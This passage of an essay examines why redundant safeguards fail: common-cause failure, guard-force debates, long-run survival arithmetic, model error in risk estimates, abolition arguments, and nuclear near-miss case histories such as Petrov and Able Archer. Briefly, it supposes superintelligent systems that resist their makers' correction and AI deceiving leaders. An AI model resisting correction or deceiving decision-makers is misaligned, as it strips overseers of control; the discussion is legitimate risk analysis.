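| 4 | 1 in 100,000,000 | 5.0 in 10,000 |

With three safeguards, a small shared weakness makes disaster about 500 times more likely than simple multiplication suggests. Adding a fourth safeguard reduces the risk by less than 0.2 per cent, while halving b would cut it almost in half. Making the existing safeguards less alike is therefore likely to be a better use of money than adding another copy.

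b is hard to measure. Engineers could test two components together and count how often both fail, but joint failures are so rare that the test would again take far too long. They can also give separate teams the same task and hope the designs have different faults. Downer reports experiments in which such designs did better than identical copies, but worse than they would have if their failures were independent. Teams with similar training tend to make similar choices, and all the designs must work in the same weather.

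The shared cause is often a person. On one three-engined Lockheed airliner, the same maintenance staff refitted the oil lines on every engine without the seals that prevent leaks, and more than one engine failed in flight. Backups also need a person or device to notice a failure and switch over. If that mechanism has its own backup, something must manage that backup too, which leads to the same regress as with overseers.

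An extra component can also do harm directly. Downer imagines an aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a one in ten chance of failing during a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. With two engines, the chance of disaster is about 2.8 per cent a flight. With four, it rises to about 3.9 per cent. The chance of losing every engine almost disappears, but twice as many engines might explode. Boeing used the same reasoning, with much smaller probabilities, to argue that its 777 is safer with two engines.

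### When the safeguards are people

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts urged the United States to put more guards at its nuclear facilities. Sagan, in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), warned that this could make the facilities less secure, and gave three reasons:

- **Common-mode error.** This is another name for common-cause failure. Any new guard may be working for the attackers, and one insider can defeat the rest. If each guard has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being an infiltrator, a force of ten has about a 1 per cent chance of containing one, and a force of fifty about 5 per cent.
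- **Social shirking.** People take less care when they expect somebody else to do the job.
- **Overcompensation.** People who feel safer take more risks, such as running more hazardous facilities because the guards seem adequate.

In the formula, these correspond to a larger b, a p that rises with n, and more occasions when the safeguards have to work.

Sagan's example of shirking is a 1994 accident in which two American F-15 pilots shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over the no-fly zone in Iraq. Carroll (2004), in a comment on Sagan's article, recounts that the pilots were supposed to identify the helicopters independently. If each pilot trusts the other to be careful, two checks may be less reliable than one. More generally, Carroll argues that technically independent people or parts may be "socially coupled". The case is not a pure example of shirking, since two pilots who expect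 an enemy can also make the same honest mistake.

In *With safety and security, more can be less*, Norman (2004) suspects that shirking contributed to the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which more than 100 people had helped review. Switches installed upside down apparently caused the crash. Norman's suspicion is reasonable but hard to test, because nobody knows what ten reviewers would have found. He adds that dedicated workers defeat safeguards that get in their way, for example by propping open locked doors, much as Feaver's restricted subordinates invent work-arounds.

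In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) accepted that guards affect one another's performance, and added some reasons why a hurried expansion could go wrong. Managers may make existing guards work longer hours, skimp on background checks or hold down pay, and interviews suggested that all of this was happening at some American nuclear plants. But he pointed out that none of this shows that extra guards are useless, and that Sagan had not claimed it did.

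Adding guards can also reduce risk. Guards at some plants said they would probably run from an attack because they were hopelessly outgunned. A larger force might stand and fight. It would also have enough people to apply the two-person rule to critical tasks, and it could better survive a traitor. If three attackers face five guards, one of whom has changed sides, the defenders are in serious trouble, but one traitor among twenty guards should make little difference.

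Bunn also showed how much Sagan's illustration of shirking depended on an arbitrary choice. Sagan assumed that a lone guard is 75 per cent effective and that each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Six guards are then worth nothing. Bunn instead multiplied everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, or by 0.95, for each additional guard. If an attack succeeds only when every guard fails, and they fail independently, the force stops this share of attacks:

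| Guards | Subtract 15 points each time | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn found multiplying more plausible, because many facilities employ large guard forces, and the experienced people who run them evidently do not think a handful of guards is the limit. That is weak evidence, since they could all be wrong. But he was right that nobody could work out the shape of the curve from first principles, and that no public data existed on how strong these effects are. He proposed collecting some from exercises in which mock attackers and real guards fight with harmless weapons. The guards know when an exercise is taking place, so the results will probably not reveal shirking, which is what Sagan worried about.

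Any fixed value of p is also a problem because a terrorist, unlike a storm, looks for the weakest safeguard. Bunn noted that a force that is highly effective against three attackers may be grossly inadequate against ten, so officials have to decide how large an attack the force must defeat. That decision is political because it determines what operators pay and what risk everyone else accepts.

In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) tested Sagan's three mechanisms in a computer simulation. In the 2007 conference version, a country starts with eight guards but needs ten, and managers keep hiring until security seems adequate. This works when the simulation includes none of Sagan's mechanisms. When guards can be infiltrators and managers' capacity to supervise them stays fixed, security improves for a while and then falls before reaching the target. People notice the fall and managers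 hire more guards, which reduces security further.

Shirking alone wasted money, but security still reached its target. Shirking did, however, make the damage from infiltration worse. Overcompensation alone did not make security backfire either, but it led managers to expand their risky activities until the guards were barely adequate, however weak the terrorists were at the start, which left the system exposed to infiltration. Ghaffarzadegan counts these results as support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses, common-mode error and shirking, though only common-mode error made extra guards counterproductive by itself.

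The simulation's results depend on assumptions that no field data supported. One is that each guard's chance of being an infiltrator rises twentyfold once the force exceeds its supervisors' capacity by a fifth. With such a steep rise, it is unsurprising that infiltration dominates the results. Expanding supervision along with the force makes sense even if the true rise is smaller. When the managers in the simulation did this, security recovered and stayed near its target.

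### The same risk, year after year

Safeguards also have to keep working. If r_t is the hazard rate in year t, the chance of surviving T years is

S(T) = (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − r_T)

At a constant risk of 0.1 per cent a year, civilisation has about a 90 per cent chance of surviving a century, a 37 per cent chance of surviving a millennium and a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 years. If the annual risk is ten times smaller, each decline takes about ten times as long, but the chance of survival still falls towards zero.

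The result is different if the risk keeps falling fast enough. Suppose it is 10 per cent in the first century and halves in every later one. The chance of surviving forever is then 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × …, which is about 81 per cent. Disaster remains possible in every century, but the later risks are so small that even an endless series of them adds little to the total risk.

The chance of surviving forever is above zero if the risks from all periods add up to a finite total and no single period brings certain disaster. Otherwise it is zero. In the example, the risks add up to 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = 20 per cent. The chance of a disaster at some time cannot exceed this sum, so the chance of surviving forever is at least 80 per cent.

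A risk can fall forever and still not meet this condition. If it is 10 per cent in the first century, 10/2 per cent in the second, 10/3 per cent in the third and so on, the sum of the risks grows without limit. The chance of survival is about 47 per cent after 1,000 centuries and 24 per cent after a million, and it continues to fall towards zero.

This explains why Ord thinks that a low but constant risk is not enough for existential security. At 1 per cent a century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average. If the risk started at 1 per cent and fell by a tenth each century, humanity would have a better than 90 per cent chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. Ord compares existential risk to a strict budget that people must spread over their whole future. If the future has an end, a tiny enough constant risk can fit within that budget. For example, one chance in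 100 trillion each year adds up to about 1 per cent over a trillion years.

People can therefore have good prospects over the very long run without ever having a guarantee, but the institutions responsible would have to keep improving, or at least never get worse for long. Ord sees some reason for hope, since a good institution can reduce the risk in many centuries at once, and there may be only a limited number of dangerous technologies to discover.

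### Whether risk can be expected to fall so far

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that anybody has given good grounds for expecting such a fall. *High risk, low reward* (Thorstad 2023) addresses people who believe both that existential risk is very high, say 20 per cent this century, and that reducing it has astronomical value. In the paper's simplest model, each century of human life has the same value v and brings the same risk r, so the expected value of the future is v(1 − r)/r. This is worth only four centuries at 20 per cent risk, and nearly a thousand at 0.1 per cent.

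In this model, cutting the present century's risk by a tenth adds a tenth of the value of one century, whether the risk was 20 per cent or 2 per cent. When the risk is higher, the cut prevents more disasters, but the people it saves face the same high risk in the next century, and the two effects cancel exactly. Even institutions that removed all risk for N centuries would add only N centuries of value, and Thorstad finds it implausible that anything founded today will still be reducing risk millions of years from now.

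The most promising escape is what he calls the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan. It holds that risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. If the risk is 20 per cent a century for two centuries and 0.1 per cent a century after that, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries of human life. If the high risk lasts twenty centuries instead, the same cut is worth less than half a century, because humanity will probably not survive to reach the safe period.

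Thorstad then asks what could produce such a steep fall. Some writers expect humanity to grow wiser, but he replies that they seldom explain how, and that familiar kinds of progress are too small. For example, some countries already contain more than 5 per cent of the world's people, so uniting all countries would multiply the population their governments care about by at most twenty, which he considers far short of what the hypothesis needs. Others expect settling other planets to protect people. This would help against asteroids, but Ord estimates the natural risk this century at 1 in 10,000 and the total at 1 in 6, and a pathogen or a hostile AI could also travel to Mars.

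Thorstad takes an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner most seriously. In the model, as people grow richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose by dying. A society that allocates its resources optimally therefore moves workers and research from consumption to safety, and under certain conditions it does so fast enough to drive existential risk towards zero. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas the people he is addressing mostly fear new technology. He adds that safety technology can be dangerous too, since the means of deflecting an asteroid away from the Earth could also deflect one towards it. Real societies also don't allocate resources optimally, partly because safety is a global public good.

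These objections show that the case for a steep fall in risk is incomplete, but they do not rule it out. Thorstad leaves out the argument that advanced AI might end the period of danger, because it raises too many questions for one paper. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) is more hopeful, citing recent history and forecasts as some evidence that science could eventually reduce the danger. If so, faster science might shorten the dangerous period.

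His test is stricter in one way than a test of whether institutions can provide security, and more lenient in another. A fall in risk from 20 per cent to 1 per cent a century would disappoint anyone seeking astronomical value, yet it would raise humanity's expected lifetime from about five centuries to about a hundred. But even a constant risk of 0.01 per cent a century, the lowest level in his main table, would not meet the condition for surviving forever.

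### When the calculation itself is wrong

Every number above depends on a model that somebody may have got wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what this does to very small probabilities. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument in a risk report is sound. The report estimates P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if its own argument is sound. The chance that people actually face is

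P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument looks solid, so readers put the chance that it is flawed at only one in a thousand, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed at one in a thousand too. The chance that the argument is flawed and a catastrophe happens is then 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, which brings the total to just over one in a million. This is about a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong. A better calculation that used the same argument and lowered the estimate to one in a trillion would hardly change the total.

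The chance that the report is flawed may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true error rate is probably higher. People make mistakes even in simple arithmetic. Studies of hospitals, where a mistake can kill, found that 1 to 2 per cent of doses were wrong. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 per cent of the statistical results contained errors. These figures come mostly from medicine, and physicists may be more careful, but they are unlikely to be a million times more careful.

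Errors also occur in the literature on existential risk. A draft of Thorstad's paper gives the value of 160 centuries for a later risk of 0.1 per cent a century, but its own table and formula give 16 for that risk and 160 for a risk of 0.01 per cent. The error does not affect his argument, but a similar one in a safety report could matter a great deal.

According to Ord and colleagues, an argument can fail because its background theory is inadequate, its model leaves out something important, or somebody has miscalculated. For the laboratory with three safeguards, the problem is in the model, which assumes that the safeguards are independent. Suppose the managers are 98 per cent sure of this, and expect the 5 per cent share of common causes if they are wrong. Their estimate should then be about 11 in a million, not one in a million, even though they are probably right about the independence.

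Uncertainty could equally well make the true risk lower when the estimated probability is middling, but an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall and a great deal of room to rise. Although every argument might be flawed, Ord and colleagues argue that calculations can still reassure, because two independent arguments are less likely to both be wrong than either one alone. Two arguments that share an assumption can fail together, as safeguards can.

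The correction is proportionally largest for the smallest claimed probabilities. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) cites a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. If the argument behind such a figure had a one in a million chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe given a flaw were also one in a million, the risk would be 10⁻¹². That may still be acceptable, but it is at least 10²⁸ times the figure in the talk.

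For larger risks the correction hardly matters, since it might change 10 per cent to 10.001 per cent. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) puts advanced AI in this category, describing the claimed probabilities of disaster as "very far from tiny". Concern about AI therefore need not rest on a minute chance of an enormous loss. But the estimates are contested expert judgments, and people have to act on them anyway because doing nothing is also a choice.

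### The case for giving the technology up

Some people conclude from the arithmetic of time that better safeguards only postpone disaster. Their argument has the following form:

1. As long as people keep the technology, the yearly risk of catastrophe will never fall below some fixed amount above zero.
2. A risk that never falls below a fixed amount makes catastrophe practically certain in the end.
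3. So people should give the technology up.

The first step, that no institution can keep reducing the risk, needs its own evidence. The second step is sound mathematics. The third depends on the assumption that giving up the technology is possible and leads to a smaller risk.

Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente, in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons* (2026), apply this reasoning to nuclear weapons. They argue that if the weapons remain, somebody will eventually use them, because leaders must decide within minutes, with ordinary human minds and increasingly while facing deception by AI. They see reducing the likelihood of use now and working towards abolition as steps on the same path. Their prediction concerns any use of nuclear weapons, which would be terrible but need not end civilisation, so the same reasoning gives a lower and less certain figure for existential catastrophe.

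Uncertainty about the yearly risk also affects the chance of long-term survival, and estimates of the yearly risk of nuclear war vary widely. Suppose a person thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be 0.2 per cent or practically zero. The average is 0.1 per cent, but the chance of surviving a millennium is about 57 per cent, compared with 37 per cent if the risk were known to be 0.1 per cent. The reasoning in *Probing the Improbable* also lowers the estimate when a model makes disaster almost certain, because the model may be wrong. An abolitionist can still reply that a 43 per cent chance of disaster is enough to justify abolition.

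The argument about superintelligence differs because nobody has built one, so giving it up means not building it. Suppose that each project to build one has a 5 per cent chance of producing a system that its makers cannot control or correct. If 20 projects go ahead and their risks are independent, the chance that at least one produces such a system is about 64 per cent. Abstaining is easier because no army yet depends on a superintelligence and there is nothing to dismantle. But it could also mean giving up more, since the possible benefits are much larger than those of a bomb. The assumption that the risk stays constant is again disputable, because developers might learn from the early projects, or the first success might prevent later failures.

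Critics of abolition reply that governments can dismantle every warhead, but physicists will still know how to make them. Similarly, a ban on superintelligence would leave behind the research papers and the people who wrote them, and better computer chips might make a secret project cheaper each year. Abolition therefore replaces the risk from existing weapons or systems with the risk that somebody will make them again. Abolitionists can answer that this is still an improvement, since a state that has to rebuild its bombs cannot destroy a city twenty minutes after a false alarm.

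A harder objection is that rearmament could be unstable. In a serious crisis between states without nuclear weapons, each would fear that the other was rebuilding its arsenal. The first to succeed would briefly have a monopoly, so each would have a reason to race, and perhaps to attack the other's factories first. Suppose that rearmament begins in 1 per cent of years. If it leads to nuclear war one time in 20, the yearly risk is 0.05 per cent, half the 0.1 per cent in the earlier example. If it leads to war one time in five, the risk is 0.2 per cent, and abolition has doubled it. These numbers are invented, and nobody has experience of a disarmed world on which to base better ones. The collapse of a ban on superintelligence could set off a similar race and leave each developer less time to check its work.

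A ban also needs enforcers, and they are as fallible as the people who now guard the weapons. If the chance that the ban collapses in any given year never falls below some fixed amount, the abolitionist's own reasoning implies that it too will almost certainly collapse eventually. Giving the enforcers power over every state might make collapse less likely, but it would also bring the dangers of world government.

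The abolitionist's best answer is that a ban can fail without causing a catastrophe. If inspectors discover an illegal bomb programme before it has produced many bombs, other states may have months to stop it and restore the ban. A ban on superintelligence can be restored in this way only if somebody detects the illegal project before it succeeds. If the resulting system would be strong enough to resist correction, enforcement has to stop every such project before it succeeds.

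## Case histories: nuclear weapons failures from missile crews to heads of government

Calculating how well safeguards work requires evidence of how people and equipment fail in practice. For nuclear weapons, most of this evidence comes from a few dozen episodes since 1945 in which a false alarm, a blunder or a crisis made somebody fear a nuclear attack or prepare for one. These episodes involve people at every level of authority, from a technician who loads a tape to a president who orders an alert and hides the reason for it.

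Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014) collected thirteen such episodes in *Too Close for Comfort*, written for the London policy institute Chatham House. They chose cases in which people contemplated using nuclear weapons and, in the researchers' view, nearly did so through misjudgment or misperception. They therefore excluded accidents with the weapons themselves, thefts of uranium, and the Berlin crisis of 1961, in which they thought both sides were hedging deliberately.

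| Date | Case | Cause, according to the study |
|---|---|---|
| October 1962 | Soviet submarines near Cuba | Miscommunication |
| 27 October 1962 | British bombers and missiles on alert | Escalation of a conflict |
| 27 October 1962 | US spy plane strays over the Soviet Union | Escalation and miscommunication |
| November 1962 | False warning in a spy's code | Espionage |
| October 1973 | Israel in the Arab–Israeli war | Escalation of a conflict |
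| November 1979 | False alarm in the United States | Exercise tape |
| June 1980 | False alarm in the United States | Faulty computer chip |
| September 1983 | False alarm in the Soviet Union | Technical error |
| November 1983 | NATO exercise Able Archer | Misperception of an exercise |
| August 1991 | Attempted coup in the Soviet Union | Loss of command and control |
| January 1995 | Norwegian research rocket | Mistaken identity |
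| May–June 1999 | India and Pakistan at Kargil | Escalation of a conflict |
| 2001–2002 | India and Pakistan over Kashmir | Escalation of a conflict |

Lewis and colleagues warn that many more cases may remain hidden. They relied on declassified papers, memoirs and interviews, so countries that publish more look worse. They list no cases from China or North Korea, but that is weak evidence that nothing has gone wrong there.

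Some cases are much less alarming than others. On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, British bomber crews sat in their cockpits for some hours, ready to take off within five minutes. The official record gives fifteen minutes, and the reason for the difference remains unclear. But Prime Minister Harold Macmillan had told his commanders to do nothing conspicuous, and Lewis and colleagues do not describe anyone as being about to order an attack.

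### Crews and technicians

On 9 November 1979 the computers of NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a full-scale Soviet strike because a technician had put a training tape into a live computer. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, missile crews went on the highest alert, bomber crews boarded their aircraft, and the airborne command post took off without the president it was meant to carry. Senator Charles Percy, who was at NORAD headquarters, recalled that panic broke out.

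The alarm lasted six minutes, until officers compared it with data from other sensors. The Union of Concerned Scientists mentions satellites, while Lewis and colleagues mention a radar system. Either way, engineers had deliberately built sensors that did not depend on the computer with the tape in it, so one mistake could not make them all give false readings.

NORAD then made sure that training tapes could not run on its main system. Less than seven months later, on 3 June 1980, its screens showed another attack, this time because of a faulty chip. The earlier fix had dealt only with training tapes. According to The Black Vault, a website that publishes declassified documents, the screens showed two missiles, then none, then 200, and these erratic numbers helped operators recognise a false alarm. Meanwhile, bomber crews had started their engines.

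In a memo to President Jimmy Carter, which Time later reported, Defense Secretary Harold Brown admitted that the automated parts of the warning system would occasionally mislead people again. But he saw "no chance" that anyone would do something irretrievable because of ambiguous computer data. The strength of this guarantee depended on the people who read the screens.

The most famous story about these alarms is poorly supported. In it, the military aide William Odom telephones Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, in the middle of the night to report 220 Soviet missiles, then corrects the figure to 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski would have called the president, Odom rings again to say that no other system has detected the missiles. Unredacted (2012) reproduces an account by Robert Gates, a later defence secretary, who blamed the exercise tape, which would date the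 call to 1979. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* attributes the alarm to routine testing of an overworked computer. Lewis and colleagues place the call in June 1980 and blame the chip. Odom's notes, declassified decades later, raise doubts about whether the call happened as Brzezinski described it.

On 30 August 2007, a crew at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded six cruise missiles under the wings of a B-52 bomber without noticing that they still carried nuclear warheads. The bomber flew them to Louisiana, and the air force lost track of the warheads for 36 hours. Somebody had changed the plan for moving the missiles without recording the change in the base's paperwork. The team that opened the storage building did not verify what was inside. Three separate groups should then have checked the missiles but did not carry out the procedure.

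No safeguard stopped the flight, and the mistake ended when crews at the other base noticed the warheads. An explosion was still very unlikely, but if something had gone wrong in the air, the pilots would not have known to follow the emergency procedures for nuclear weapons.

Three independent checks would rarely all fail at once, so a shared cause is much more plausible. Gates, by then defence secretary, blamed a long decline in the air force's care of nuclear weapons. He told the staff at Minot there was no room for error. Five years later the base received the equivalent of a "D" in an inspection, and the air force removed 17 officers from launch duty.

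### Duty officers and commanders

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was covering another officer's shift at Serpukhov-15, the control centre for the Soviet Union's warning satellites. The system reported five American missiles on their way. Petrov was supposed to pass the warning up at once, because his superiors would have only eight to ten minutes to retaliate. He instead told them it was a false alarm.

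Petrov had two reasons for thinking the alarm was false. Soviet planners expected an American first strike to involve far more than five missiles, and the system could not find the missiles' exhaust trails. Neither reason was proof, and he had to wait another 15 to 20 minutes to learn that he was right. The satellite had probably mistaken reflected sunlight for a launch. He improvised his decision, although he drew on his scientific training and his knowledge of the equipment.

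Petrov probably stopped a false alarm from going further up a chain of command in which several other people could still have stopped it. Lewis and colleagues point out that somebody higher up might have reached the same conclusion as Petrov, and they cite General Valery Yarynich, a Soviet expert on nuclear command, for the view that such alarms were frequent. Pavel Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, argues that the leadership would not have launched on satellite data alone. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) overstates Petrov's role by giving the popular version, in which only his doubts prevented a Soviet launch.

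The officers on Soviet submarines in October 1962 had fewer superiors to check their decisions. Four of the submarines sailed for Cuba with nuclear torpedoes, which their officers could fire in some circumstances without asking Moscow. The US Navy planned to drop small practice charges to make submarines surface. Washington told the Soviet government about the plan, but nobody told the submarine crews.

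When the charges exploded around the submarine B-59, its captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach Moscow and thought a war might already have begun. Another officer, Vadim Orlov, recalled Savitsky shouting that they would die but would sink the American ships. Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer on board, persuaded Savitsky to wait for orders. Orlov thought the political officer also helped persuade him.

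The rules for firing B-59's torpedo helped prevent its use, because they required three senior officers to agree. On the other submarines, only the captain and the political officer had to agree. If Savitsky had commanded one of those, he would not have needed Arkhipov's consent, and Arkhipov would not have been aboard to refuse.

A second officer's presence could also have the opposite effect. Nikolai Shumkov, the captain of B-130, ordered his crew to prepare torpedoes mainly because he feared that his political officer, whom the Soviet state had appointed to keep captains loyal, would report him for reluctance.

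American commanders could also act alone in some circumstances. Daniel Ellsberg, who studied nuclear command as an analyst at the RAND Corporation, described in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) how President Dwight Eisenhower had secretly authorised some senior commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from Washington. Ellsberg found that the commander in the Pacific had passed similar authority down to his own subordinates. This deliberate policy favoured the "always" side of the always/never dilemma. It relied on each officer to judge whether a loss of contact meant war or a broken cable.

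A pilot's navigation error during the Cuban missile crisis showed that individual fighter pilots had the practical power to fire nuclear weapons. On 27 October 1962, Captain Charles Maultsby was flying a U-2 spy plane near the North Pole to collect air samples when he lost his way because the northern lights hid the stars. He flew into Soviet airspace, and Soviet fighters took off to shoot him down. Two American F-102 fighters went to escort him home. Because of the crisis, their ground crews had replaced the usual missiles with nuclear ones. Only the president could authorise their use, but each pilot flew alone and could physically fire them by pressing a few buttons.

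Maultsby realised where he was when he picked up Russian music on his radio. He turned back towards Alaska, ran out of fuel and glided clear of Soviet territory, while the Soviet fighters had to break off to refuel. Nobody had designed any of this as a safeguard. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, later wrote to President John F. Kennedy that Soviet forces could easily have mistaken the aircraft for a nuclear bomber.

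### Heads of government

At the top of the chain of command, a dangerous act may be deliberate. In October 1969 President Richard Nixon secretly put American nuclear forces on a higher alert to make Soviet and North Vietnamese leaders believe that he might do anything to end the war in Vietnam. The order to commanders did not state its purpose. Late in the month, as Scott Sagan and the historian Jeremi Suri recounted in a 2003 article, B-52s carrying thermonuclear weapons flew towards the Soviet Union and back over the polar ice. Nixon ended the alert himself, and no other safeguard played a part. He later argued that opponents are less likely to push an unpredictable president too far.

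By the summer of 1974, as Watergate was forcing Nixon from office, his officials worried about his drinking and state of mind. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told military commanders to check with him before carrying out any unusual order from the White House. The evidence consists mostly of later recollections. If the story is true, Schlesinger improvised the safeguard without legal authority. It would also have been risky, because a defense secretary could use the same power to block a sober president's orders.

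Heads of government can restrain other officials. In the first days of the 1973 Arab–Israeli war, Israel's defence minister, Moshe Dayan, asked Prime Minister Golda Meir to authorise preparations for a nuclear demonstration, and she refused, according to Arnan Azaryahu, an aide to one of her advisers. Azaryahu thought Dayan had waited until the chief of staff left the room. The adviser worried that Dayan might not report the refusal, and urged Meir to tell the head of the nuclear agency herself.

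This kind of control depends on the leader knowing what is going on. During the 1999 fighting between India and Pakistan at Kargil, President Bill Clinton told Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, that the Pakistani army had moved its nuclear warheads. Sharif later said he had not known this. The army chief, Pervez Musharraf, maintained that Sharif had known all about the incursion that started the fighting, so one of them was probably protecting his reputation.

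In August 1991 the leaders of a coup isolated the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, and the defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, took his nuclear briefcase, the device through which a leader authorises a launch. Men who supported the coup held the other two briefcases. As a safeguard in case a president was out of reach, designers had arranged for his authority to pass to the holders of those briefcases, so isolating Gorbachev gave his power over the weapons to the coup's supporters.

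The plotters could have authorised retaliation against an attack, but experts disagree about whether they could have launched a first strike. Yazov also put the armed forces on increased readiness. According to Yarynich, the military understood the danger and did everything it could to keep the situation stable. The commanders of the nuclear forces later insisted that they had never risked losing control. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but the coup collapsed after three days without any known attempt to use the weapons. The weapons stayed under control because officers improvised and were cautious, even though they did not all agree about the coup.

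On 25 January 1995 a clerical failure made the formal procedure necessary, and the procedure worked. Norwegian scientists had launched a large rocket to study the northern lights. Five weeks earlier, Norway had sent neighbouring states a letter giving the launch site, the landing zone and a range of possible dates, but the letter apparently never reached the Russian radar crews. To them the rocket looked like a Trident, a nuclear missile carried by American submarines. A single missile was unlikely to be an all-out attack, but it could have been an attempt to blind Russia's radars before one.

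Within minutes, President Boris Yeltsin had a nuclear briefcase in front of him. He and the chief of the general staff followed the rocket's path by telephone until they could tell that it would land outside Russia. They acted as the system's designers intended, but the design relied on the judgment of a president whose heavy drinking Lewis and colleagues list among their concerns.

### Between governments: Able Archer 83

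From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO practised its procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in a war with the Soviet Union. The exercise, Able Archer 83, came two months after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board, and just before the United States was due to station new missiles in Europe. The National Security Archive (2018) published a speech in which Yuri Andropov, who was then head of the KGB and had become the Soviet leader by 1983, told his officers that from 1981 their main objective was not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike.

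The KGB therefore gave its agents abroad a list of warning signs to look for, and Able Archer supplied several. NATO staff moved to wartime headquarters and tried out new release procedures. In a related exercise, aircraft had brought 19,000 American soldiers to Europe under radio silence. The National Security Archive (2013) counts at least four features that earlier exercises had lacked. Moscow wrongly told its London station that American bases had gone on alert.

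Soviet forces reacted by keeping fighter-bombers in East Germany loaded with nuclear bombs around the clock, according to American intelligence records that Jones and Hoffman cite in *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets*. American investigators concluded in a secret report, which the US government released in 2015, that the United States might inadvertently have put its relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger".

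But soldiers can take precautions against an attack they do not expect. General Andrian Danilevich, who was on the Soviet general staff at the time, said that nobody there thought a nuclear strike was imminent. General Ivan Yesin said that they knew it was an exercise but could not completely rule out a real attack. *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), by the historian Simon Miles, uses archives from the former Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, to argue that Soviet leaders did not think NATO was about to attack.

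The Soviet alerts are well documented, but it is much less certain that fear prompted them. They could have been dangerous either way, because NATO might have responded with an alert of its own. Leonard Perroots, an American air force intelligence chief in Europe, noticed unusual Soviet activity and advised against raising Western readiness in response. He had no instructions for such a case and did not know how seriously some people in Moscow were taking the exercise. The White House had earlier withdrawn President Ronald Reagan from the exercise because it worried about how realistic his participation would look to Moscow. Soviet analysts who received alarming reports did not pass them to the leadership, either because they used better judgement than their instructions called for or because they were bad at their jobs.

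### Judgment as the fault and the remedy

Lewis and colleagues conclude that individuals have several times "saved the day", often by disobeying protocol. Their cases are better evidence that individuals saved the day than that they often disobeyed protocol to do so. The rules required Arkhipov's consent, which he withheld, and Yeltsin followed procedure. The clearest rule-breakers are Petrov and Gervase Cowell, a British intelligence officer in Moscow.

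Cowell was a handler of Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for Britain and the United States. Penkovsky's signal for an imminent Soviet attack was two telephone calls a minute apart, with three short breaths in each. Cowell received it in November 1962. He guessed correctly that the Soviets had arrested Penkovsky and extracted the code, and he told nobody in London, although he was supposed to. Penkovsky's American handler also received the signal and reported it, as the rules required. His superiors made further checks, and the main consequence was that the Soviets caught and expelled an American diplomat. Neither handler's decision led to a launch.

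Still, in nearly every case, people both made the mistakes and corrected them. A technician loaded the tape in 1979, and officers recognised the mistake by comparing the sensors. Somebody failed to deliver the Norwegian letter, and two men on the telephone waited long enough to make up for it. These cases support Feaver's warning against a launch system with no people in it.

Giving officers more discretion doesn't solve the problem, because officers like Savitsky would get it as well as officers like Arkhipov. A government also can't simply order its officers to imitate Petrov. If the five missiles had been real, his decision would have used up most of the time available for a response, and his superiors would have considered it a disaster. A country that wants its enemies to believe it will retaliate has reason to choose officers who pass warnings on.

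Lewis and colleagues think that what they call "prudent judgment" prevented disaster. It includes recognising what one does not know, and sometimes disobeying orders. They distinguish it from trained judgment, though they also give some credit to Petrov's scientific background. If prudent judgment can't be taught, institutions have to hope that the right person is on duty, as happened when Petrov covered for somebody else.

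Some of Petrov's reasoning could become procedure, however. Suppose that a warning system produces five false alarms a year, and that a real attack comes once in 500 years. The system would then produce 2,500 false alarms for each real one, so an officer who has seen only the alarm should strongly suspect a fault. A rule that nobody may act until an independent sensor also detects an attack would give an ordinary officer the benefit of Petrov's caution. NORAD tightened its standards of evidence in this direction in 1980. Waiting for confirmation takes time, which is why Lewis and colleagues made more time for decisions one of their main recommendations. Such a rule also protects only against faults that the second sensor does not share.

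### The case that the world was never so close

In *"On the Brink"—Really?* (2017), the French defence analyst Bruno Tertrais rejected the idea that the world has survived by luck. He reviewed the known alleged nuclear crises since 1945 and twelve technical incidents, and concluded that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge of nuclear weapons had been responsible, prudent and careful. He judged that the episodes ranged from "not-so-close" to "very distant".

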